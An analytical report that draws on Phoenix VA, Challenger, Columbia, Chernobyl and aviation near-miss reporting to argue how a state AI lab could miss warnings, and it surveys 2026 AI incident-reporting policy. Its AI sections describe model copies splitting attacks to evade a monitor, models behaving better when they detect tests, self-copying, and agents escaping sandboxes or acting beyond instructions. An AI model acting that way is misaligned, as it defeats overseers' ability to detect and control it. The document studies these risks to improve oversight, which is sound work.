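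The VA secretary, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after the May report, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The department took back Helman's pay rise and her $8,495 bonus, and later dismissed her. It removed the 14-day goal from employees' contracts and accepted all 24 of the inspectors' recommendations. Congress passed a law that let veterans who faced long waits see private doctors at public expense. By August, investigators were looking into 93 VA sites and had confirmed that staff manipulated waiting times throughout the system. The inspector general had warned the department about scheduling problems in 18 reports since 2005.

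The joint investigation with the FBI, which ended in 2017, found no coordinated scheme by management and no secret lists, which weakens the case that frightened managers falsified the figures. Investigators blamed low-level schedulers for the false dates, and attributed their behaviour to poor training, miscommunication and a measure that few people understood. The requests in drawers were a separate problem. The hospital had lost about 23 clerks in autumn 2013, and the supervisor responsible for the list had been telling her bosses for a year that she couldn't cope. Waiting times also made up only about 8 to 10 per cent of Helman's performance rating.

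That weakens the case as evidence about fear, though it doesn't rule out fear. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on the access figures, and one clinic chief said her boss had kept pressing her to meet the target. Phoenix is stronger evidence that people can end up pursuing a measure instead of the thing it measures, even when hardly anyone intends to deceive. In 2012 Helman had told supervisors to be "very ethical" and to report any cover-up, but this didn't help much.

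### How a lab could pass its tests and miss the danger

AI labs test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network. They may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose a state lab may not release a model that solves more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Its staff run every task, the model solves 12 per cent, and an outside reviewer who repeats the tests gets the same result. In its safety case, the lab argues that the model is poor at hacking and that a monitoring program would block any attack it tried. All of this could be true, but the tests covered only a single copy of the model working alone for a few hours. After the release, a customer runs 500 copies for a week, and the copies divide an attack into small steps that each look harmless to the monitor.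 The staff followed the procedure, but none of its tasks could have revealed the danger.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. The lab's test records would then be accurate but would not show how the model behaves outside tests, much as Phoenix's records left out the time patients waited before a clerk created their appointment.

Checklists work well in aviation because pilots have had a century of accidents to learn from and this year's aircraft is much like last year's. AI has had few serious accidents, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessors could not. Safety tests may also go out of date quickly. If a lab takes nine months to write and approve a test, and finishes a new model every four months, the test will be about two models behind when it comes into use. An engineer may know this and still prefer the old test because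 her superiors have approved it.

AI developers can also game a test without meaning to, whereas in the NHS somebody had to deliberately change the ambulance's arrival time. Engineers who see a model fail a safety test will naturally train it on similar examples until it passes. This may make the model safer in general or only teach it to handle that kind of question, and the score alone won't show which.

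The tests can still be useful. If the model solved 60 per cent of the hacking tasks, the lab would have learned something important, whatever the tests left out. But the lab learns much less from a pass than from a fail, and a pass protects the official who signs the release equally well whether or not the test was any good.

### Companies fill in forms too

A defender of a state lab could reply that private companies also do paperwork to protect themselves from blame. Artinger and colleagues note that consulting firms sell this kind of cover to both private and public managers. They also cite a survey in which 93 per cent of American doctors, most of whom don't work for the government, admitted to defensive practices such as ordering unnecessary scans. Their own survey had no private comparison group, so it doesn't show that officials are worse. A company might find it easier than a federal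 agency to drop useless forms, but it could also drop useful ones when a rival was about to release a model.

Documents also let outsiders check what an organisation has done. The inspectors could calculate the real waits in Phoenix only because they had patients' medical records to compare with the official figures. Where clerks had destroyed the printed requests, the inspectors could not identify the veterans who had made them or confirm that they ever got an appointment. The inspector general complained that VA headquarters had reduced accountability by waiving the compliance certificates for 2013. But Phoenix's earlier certificates had been wrong, and a regional team that visited the hospital in May 2013 found the problems that the certificates had not shown.

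The most helpful documents were medical records and internal emails, which people had written to treat patients or argue with colleagues. Outsiders checking a state AI lab would likewise learn more from complete test transcripts and engineers' messages than from a polished safety case. But if engineers expected investigators to use those messages against them, they might raise their doubts by phone instead.

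## When do government agencies hide or discount warnings?

Engineers working on NASA's space shuttle began warning in writing about its booster rockets in 1977, but their warnings did not prevent the loss of Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. By then, many people at NASA and its contractor knew that the boosters had a weak joint. But the officials who approved the launch did not know that the contractor's engineers had spent the previous evening arguing against it.

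### What the engineers knew about Challenger

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually known as the Rogers Commission, concluded that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

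In a 1977 test of the space shuttle's booster rocket casing, pressure bent a joint open, although Thiokol, the manufacturer, had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". He also drafted a memo in 1978 and another in 1979 for his branch chief to sign. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found no reply to either memo.

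Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found one burned to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA kept flying, and engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take. By 1984 they expected a ring to lose at most 0.090 inches, and they had tested one that still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, a ring near a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and the gas had started to burn the backup ring.

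Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, a formal block on flying until someone fixed or explained the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. His superiors outside Marshall apparently never learned of the constraint.

Other warnings lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. On the coldest launch until then, in January 1985, hot gas had blown past four of the main O-rings. Managers at Marshall saw an 18-page analysis that said low temperature had made this more likely. The one-page version for top officials in Washington didn't mention temperature.

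That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president that a similar failure in one of the joints between segments could kill a crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that the people trying to fix the joint were "creating more instructional paper than engineering data". In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Another engineer then asked to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was the reason the constraint had not come up in the pre-launch review.

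The evidence about cold was stronger than anyone at NASA or Thiokol realised. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had O-ring damage, compared with all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder. But on the eve of Challenger's launch, managers compared only the flights with damage. Those had taken place in both warm and cold weather, so temperature did not seem to matter.

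### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to drop well below freezing overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a conference call with NASA, and the call began at 8:45 that evening. On it, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

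NASA's managers disliked Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch if the contractor objected. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force them to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case with photographs and sketches until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. When Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle work, asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

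Lund later told the Rogers Commission that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its rockets were ready. That evening he felt he had to prove that they weren't: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the clearest sign of fear of blame came from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who wanted to wait. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let them fly outside the temperatures the rocket was qualified for. They told him they would pass on his concerns.

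Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor may also have been partly defensive. It gave Thiokol a veto, which should have made the launch safer, but it also meant that NASA could rely on Thiokol's signature once the company changed its mind. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned at about five the next morning that some people at Thiokol had objected, but the signed fax satisfied him.

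Reinartz and Mulloy did not take the warning to the next level of management. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to. Late that night the two men phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. They did not mention the argument with Thiokol, because Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level and already resolved. The launch director said afterwards that he would have waited for 53°F if he had known.

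The commission found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. NASA also had no system that forced every level of management to consider a waiver. Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned the previous summer that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor, so fear of losing the contract is at least as plausible a motive for them as fear of blame for an accident.

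### How NASA got used to the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a typical case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", as she put it in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading NASA's original documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that the managers made a terrible mistake but broke no rules.

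She attributes the mistake to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed them. Each time a booster came back with new damage, engineers first treated it as a greater risk. They then looked for a local cause, such as a hole in the putty that protected the O-rings, fixed it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. The boosters from the next few flights usually came back undamaged. When worse damage appeared, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted, so no single step seemed reckless. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette.

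Vaughan thinks obeying the rules made this worse. NASA's staff had to follow a huge number of procedures, and following them all reassured people that their conclusions were right. Top managers could not easily check these conclusions, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on the booster group for information about the boosters. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can conceal a problem even if nobody is trying to hide it. For example, while Thiokol's phones were on mute, NASA's staff could not hear that the engineers still objected. The engineers also did not know that people at the other sites expected NASA to call off the launch.

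If Vaughan is right, fear of blame could have done little to prevent the accident, since people who think they are being careful have no reason to worry about punishment. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that officials had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two.

Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to accept. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but Marshall did not. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Boisjoly and Ebeling were plainly frightened in 1985, although Vaughan says that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference call expecting more damage rather than a catastrophe.

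The normalisation of deviance convincingly explains why NASA kept flying the shuttle from 1981 to 1985. It explains the evening before the Challenger launch less well, because several people thought the launch was wrong but gave up arguing. Others had useful information but kept quiet because they deferred to authority or had not worked on the boosters recently. They seem to have feared speaking out of turn, which is different from fearing blame for seven deaths.

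### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

On 16 January 2003, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But foam had broken off during more than 80 per cent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and staff had come to treat repairing the resulting dents as routine maintenance.

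Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how bad the damage was. They tried three times, through different managers, to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. One request reached the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found nobody, and NASA cancelled the request. She had not asked the engineers who were assessing the impact. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

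Ham had told a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If she believed that, photographs would have seemed pointless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that sending another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. The board also described heavy pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had given managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Nobody has shown that Ham avoided the photographs to protect herself, but without them no manager had to decide what to do about a hole in the wing.

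The board wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It noted that engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint in 1985 under such an authority, but it could not have acted on the email that Rocha kept to himself.

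Vaughan worked with the board. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch after the board released its report, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

### Has NASA learned to handle dissent?

NASA faced a similar choice in 2024. On 5 June it launched two astronauts to the space station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing, for a test flight of eight to 14 days. Some of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that it could still bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA's engineers were not sure. In August, NASA decided to send Starliner back empty, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 for a SpaceX capsule. Announcing the decision, NASA's head, Bill Nelson, recalled that the agency had lost two shuttles because people could not bring information forward. This time doubt was enough to keep the crew off the capsule,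 even though the decision embarrassed both NASA and Boeing. Starliner landed safely without them, but that does not prove that the risk was small.

NASA's investigation of the flight was much less favorable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in testing and certification, and cultural problems among its findings. Scientific American reported that NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership". In February 2026, 20 months after the launch, he put the flight in NASA's most serious class of mishap, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. NASA seems to have improved at listening to doubts once a crew is in visible danger, but the leadership findings give less reason to think it handled doubts well before the launch.

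Isaacman accepted that NASA shared the blame with Boeing. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said, according to NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). This was a welcome change from the agency strategies that Hood described, but he risked little by admitting other people's mistakes. The investigators had finished their report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, a month before Isaacman took office.

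### Two accidents at the Centers for Disease Control

Early in 2014, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it. The CDC later estimated that the scientist, apparently hurrying to a meeting, had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90. In March the CDC sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. Researchers there gave it to chickens, which died when they should have become only mildly ill.

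The poultry researchers found the H5N1 and told the CDC's flu laboratory in late May. The CDC's senior leaders did not hear about it until early July. Tom Frieden, the agency's director, said he had learned of it less than two days before he told the public on 11 July.

News of an anthrax accident at another CDC laboratory reached senior officials much faster. In early June, scientists there used a new method to kill anthrax bacteria so that less secure laboratories could work with them. They checked test plates after 24 hours, saw nothing growing and sent the samples out. They meant to destroy the plates but had trouble opening the steriliser, so they put the plates back in the incubator. On 13 June, someone noticed bacteria growing on one. The laboratory reported the problem at once, and the CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, none of whom fell ill. If the steriliser had opened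 easily, the staff might never have known that they had sent out live anthrax.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, while an escaped flu virus could start a pandemic. Yet the CDC's leaders heard about the anthrax accident almost immediately, because colleagues might have inhaled the bacteria and needed treatment. No one needed treatment after the flu accident, and according to the CDC's own report, the flu staff thought they did not have to report it because the virus had never left secure laboratories.

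That could be an honest misunderstanding, but frightened employees might say the same thing. They had some reason to be frightened. In June the CDC removed the head of the anthrax laboratory from his post, although his staff had reported promptly, and he resigned the next month. Other laboratory heads could see what had happened to him. But nobody has shown that his treatment kept the flu laboratory quiet, and its silence had begun before the anthrax accident.

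### Chernobyl and the secret fault

Nobody had properly explained the reactor's most dangerous fault to the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, so they had no clear warning to discount. Control rods normally slow a nuclear reaction, but in the Soviet RBMK reactor each rod had a graphite section below it that could speed the reaction up. When operators lowered the rods from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly raised the power there.

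Engineers measured this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The designers wrote to other plants and promised changes, but nobody had modified Chernobyl's control rods by April 1986. The authorities had also kept quiet about a 1975 accident that damaged the core of an RBMK reactor near Leningrad, so operators elsewhere could not learn from it.

On the night of 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators raised nearly all the control rods during a test. This broke a rule about how many had to stay in the core, but their instructions did not explain that the emergency shutdown could become dangerous with so few rods in the core. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

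Blame avoidance is easier to see after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and in 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in prison. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted the Soviet account at first. In 1992 it corrected itself, giving much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share what designers knew. The officials who hid the faults before the accident may have acted more from a habit of secrecy than from fear of blame, since the Soviet nuclear industry had grown out of a weapons programme.

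Much of this would be harder to repeat in a democracy. The Soviet Union had no free press, opposition party or independent regulator, and it admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. In the United States, McDonald and Boisjoly testified about the Challenger launch within weeks, and newspapers printed what they said. But American journalists and members of Congress can only ask about what they have heard of, and a classified programme could leave them almost as uninformed as Chernobyl's operators were.

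Secrecy can lead an agency to discount a warning. In December 1988, debris hit the American shuttle Atlantis during the launch of a secret military mission, and the crew inspected the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Because the mission was classified, they had to send the pictures over an encrypted link that blurred them, and engineers on the ground decided the damage was minor. The commander, Robert Gibson, thought the crew might die on the way home. Atlantis landed with more than 700 damaged tiles on its heat shield.

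### How a state AI lab could lose a warning

An engineer at a state AI lab who has seen a model behave strangely three times would be in much the same position as Boisjoly. She could not say how likely a disaster was, and her manager could point out that earlier models had done similar things without causing harm. She would probably lose the argument if she had to prove that the next training run was dangerous. But her three observations might be enough to stop the run if her manager had to prove that it was safe, as NASA required of Boeing in August 2024.

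The person who decides whether to pass a warning on also matters. A manager who has to explain every delay can persuade himself that a problem has been solved and report this to his superiors without lying. The director might then receive a one-page summary and be as surprised by an accident as NASA's top officials were. Threatening the director with blame would not help much unless it made her look for bad news that her managers had not sent her.

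Classification would add official secrecy to the kind Vaughan described. Suppose five teams in a lab each see a model try to copy itself once. They will notice a pattern if they can compare notes, but if security rules stop them from discussing their work, each team may treat its case as a fluke. A secret lab would also send its models to fewer outsiders, who sometimes catch what insiders miss, as the poultry researchers did.

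These cases cannot show how often agencies mishandle warnings, because investigators study disasters far more closely than decisions that turn out fine. Suppose managers overrule worried engineers 200 times and two of those decisions end in disaster. Investigators will find an overruled warning behind both, although the other 198 were not followed by disaster. By the time of Columbia's last flight, NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 shuttle parts whose failure could have destroyed the vehicle, and nearly all of those parts worked.

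Successful warnings are even harder to find. If Reinartz had phoned Aldrich about the O-rings and NASA had waited for a warmer day, Challenger would probably have landed safely. Nobody would have known that the engineers had saved seven lives, and some people at NASA would have remembered only that Thiokol had delayed a launch without being able to prove it was unsafe.

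## What makes people report near misses?

Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation that learns only from accidents learns slowly. Near misses often have the same causes and happen much more frequently. Suppose AI agents in a state lab escape from their test environments 20 times a year, and one escape in 200 does serious harm. The lab can then expect serious harm about once a decade. If staff report every escape, the lab has about 200 chances to fix the weakness first, but if they report only one in 20, it has about ten.

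Reporting an escape may take an engineer an afternoon and embarrass her, while most of the benefit goes to other teams and the public. So she may keep quiet about her own near misses even if she sincerely wants everyone in the lab to report theirs. American aviation has spent 50 years trying to reduce the burden on people who report.

### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, strong winds forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance, descended too early and hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

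The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. In April 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA does aviation research but can't punish pilots. NASA (2021) describes the agency's role as that of an "honest-broker", separate from employers and the regulator. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the immunity that encourages people to use it.

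NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved. It sends back the strip with the reporter's name and address as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The version without names may go into a public, searchable database. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to disclose it.

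A pilot who reports his own violation also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- He broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

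The original terms were more generous. Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA in the late 1970s, objected to what he called "blanket immunity", and the agency tightened the terms in 1979. Controllers have a separate programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, with its own rules.

People also report for reasons other than immunity. About 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Many people who file reports seem simply to want a hazard fixed. In one case, NASA told Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" on the pavement.

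NASA's aviation safety reporting system received about 400 reports a month when it was new and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Its analysts choose which reports to study in detail, and AOPA reported in 2018 that their funding had been flat since 1997.

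Nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons too. The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, either. Even though flying has become safer, reports have increased more than twentyfold since the early years, partly because people can now file them online.

### Better-led hospital teams recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found the same problem with counting errors in hospitals. In a 1996 study, she asked staff in eight hospital units about their teams and nurse managers. Other researchers had counted the units' medication errors, using patients' charts and what staff told them. Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more errors on record. The highest recorded error rate among the units was about ten times the lowest.

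She suspected that the well-led teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. To check, she sent a research assistant to observe the units without telling him their error rates or survey scores. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. In units with few recorded errors, nurses were more likely to say that mistakes got people into trouble.

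Eight units are too few to be conclusive, and some of the open units may have made more errors. But the study shows why a low count can be a bad sign. A unit that makes 20 errors and records 90 per cent of them will have 18 on file, while a unit that makes 40 and records 20 per cent will have only eight. A government that judged a state AI lab by its number of recorded incidents would reward the second unit's behaviour. To distinguish the two, it would need records that don't depend on staff reporting errors, such as automatic logs.

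Fear isn't the only reason people stay silent. Anita Tucker and Edmondson reported in 2003 that when 26 nurses at nine hospitals ran into problems such as missing supplies, more than nine times out of ten they solved the immediate problem and did nothing to stop it from happening again. A nurse short of sheets might borrow some from the next ward, which helped her patient but left that ward short. The nurses were busy, and their colleagues admired people who coped without complaining. An AI engineer who restarts a misbehaving agent and gets on with her work may be doing the same thing.

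### Forgiving mistakes without forgiving everything

Many airlines and hospitals try to encourage reporting through what they call a just culture, in which managers don't punish people for honest errors but do punish recklessness and deliberate harm. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to spread the idea in the 1990s, thought that an amnesty for everyone would lack credibility, while punishing every error would end reporting. He recommended asking whether a similarly qualified colleague might have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the person who made it would do little to prevent the next one.

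Suppose an engineer types the wrong address and connects a test to the internet. Under a just culture, her manager would thank her for reporting it and change the software so that nobody else could make the same mistake. If she had known why the monitoring system was there and disconnected it anyway because it slowed her down, he could discipline her.

Critics object that just culture weakens accountability. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far by tolerating doctors who repeatedly failed to wash their hands, even though they knew the rule and could easily follow it. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for those who kept ignoring the rule, including a week's suspension from treating patients. The objection is stronger for senior officials, who could describe a decision to skip a safety test as an honest error. The managers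 who decide what counts as reckless may also have caused the problem by setting an impossible deadline or buying bad equipment.

The aviation system answers part of this objection. It protects pilots from a penalty for an accidental violation only if they report it promptly, and it does not protect them from the consequences of an accident. The system works less well as a guide when a whole group is used to breaking a rule. Reason's test would then excuse almost anyone, because a colleague would have done the same.

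### Thousands of close encounters before a collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that people had been reporting close calls there for years.

The helicopter was flying on Route 4, which ran along the Potomac River and under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, above the river's eastern shore, would have been only about 75 feet below a landing jet. Controllers usually relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists the evidence that this was dangerous, and Michigan Public (2025) gives some of the radar totals.

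| Who or what recorded the danger | Period | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, in one voluntary programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes |
| Radar | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a plane came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height |
| Radar, closest encounters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 occasions with less than 1,500 feet between them horizontally and 200 feet vertically |
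| FAA reviewers | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 automatically flagged events, none classified as a near collision |
| Pilots in the Army helicopter's brigade | Year before the collision | No hazard reports of any kind |

Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably harmless, because the pilots could see each other. But the closest ones happened about twice a month on average.

Controllers had recognised the danger long before. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also wanted to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

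The NTSB's findings suggest several reasons why the FAA did not act. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so they gave little weight to encounters that were frightening but legal, and they did not normally look at the voluntary reports. The FAA had radar data that could have revealed the pattern, but nobody used it to track how often helicopters and planes came close. Rules also required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the FAA could not produce records of any for Washington. The NTSB named the placement of the route, the missing reviews and the failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

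Some FAA employees were also afraid. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. She then described failures to report events as the rules required, and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. At the NTSB's hearing, staff had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates out of concern that the managers were influencing the subordinates' answers. After the collision, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, which Homendy thought didn't fit well with the culture the agency claimed to have.

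Yet fear cannot explain most of the failure. Controllers said they were comfortable using their reporting programme, and people filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. The information reached the FAA, but its senior managers did little with it. The controllers coped with too much traffic by "making it work", much as the nurses did. Until 2023, the tower's supervisors had to record when and why they asked one controller to handle both planes and helicopters, and keeping that paperwork might even have helped. The NTSB thought that dropping the rule made supervisors less likely to consider the risk, and one controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision.

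Fear is a less likely explanation for the Army's low rate of reporting. Investigators found that its pilots generally felt free to raise safety concerns with their commanders, but the pilots hardly used the formal reporting system. They gave no reason. Some pilots may have thought a report would take too long or change nothing. Others may not have known that they had come close to a jet, because the alarm sounded only in the jet's cockpit and nobody routinely told the helicopter's operator. When one operator learned that its helicopters had set off these alarms, it changed its procedures.

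Under just culture, it would have been unclear how the Army should respond to one habit. An instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported seeing another aircraft before he had found it, if he knew it was too far away to be a threat. This broke FAA rules, and the NTSB thinks the instructor on the helicopter that crashed had probably developed the same habit. If so, he was doing what the system had taught pilots to do, since controllers expected a quick answer, rather than simply making a mistake. Punishing him before the accident might have saved lives, or might have taught other pilots to keep quiet about the habit.

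The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the collision. It removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about 12 years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for a change.

### Reporting rules for AI companies

The US government began designing a reporting process for AI in October 2026. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a government website during testing. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force under Jay Clayton, said that companies had to disclose such incidents and repair the harm. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated"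 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a hacker tricks the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident.

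The agencies were right to include near misses, but these practices don't require anyone to report them. Under its charter, the task force is to consider whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, according to the Hindustan Times, and Clayton said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the task force's statement eight days earlier that companies already had to report. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary from November, points out that no federal law requires such reports and that the task force is not a regulator.

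Later decisions have not settled this. In early November, Michael promised a list of the laws that apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*. In mid-November, the task force reportedly advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that reported serious incidents. This would bring the policy closer to the aviation model, but the claim comes from a software company's blog post, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on an unnamed official and contradicts itself about the day of the meeting. By early December, companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Those deadlines concern audits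 rather than incident reports.

States have gone further. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. But LawAI thinks it is far from clear that these laws covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. If lawyers can't tell whether a real break-in counts, companies are unlikely to report an escape that hurt nobody. In November, advisers to California's governor recommended expanding the reporting rules, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

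*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a broader definition. Before releasing a model, a company would write down why it believed the model did not threaten national security. It would then have to tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakened one of those claims. If a company had claimed that its monitor would catch every escape attempt, it would have to report any attempt the monitor missed, even if an engineer stopped the agent in time.

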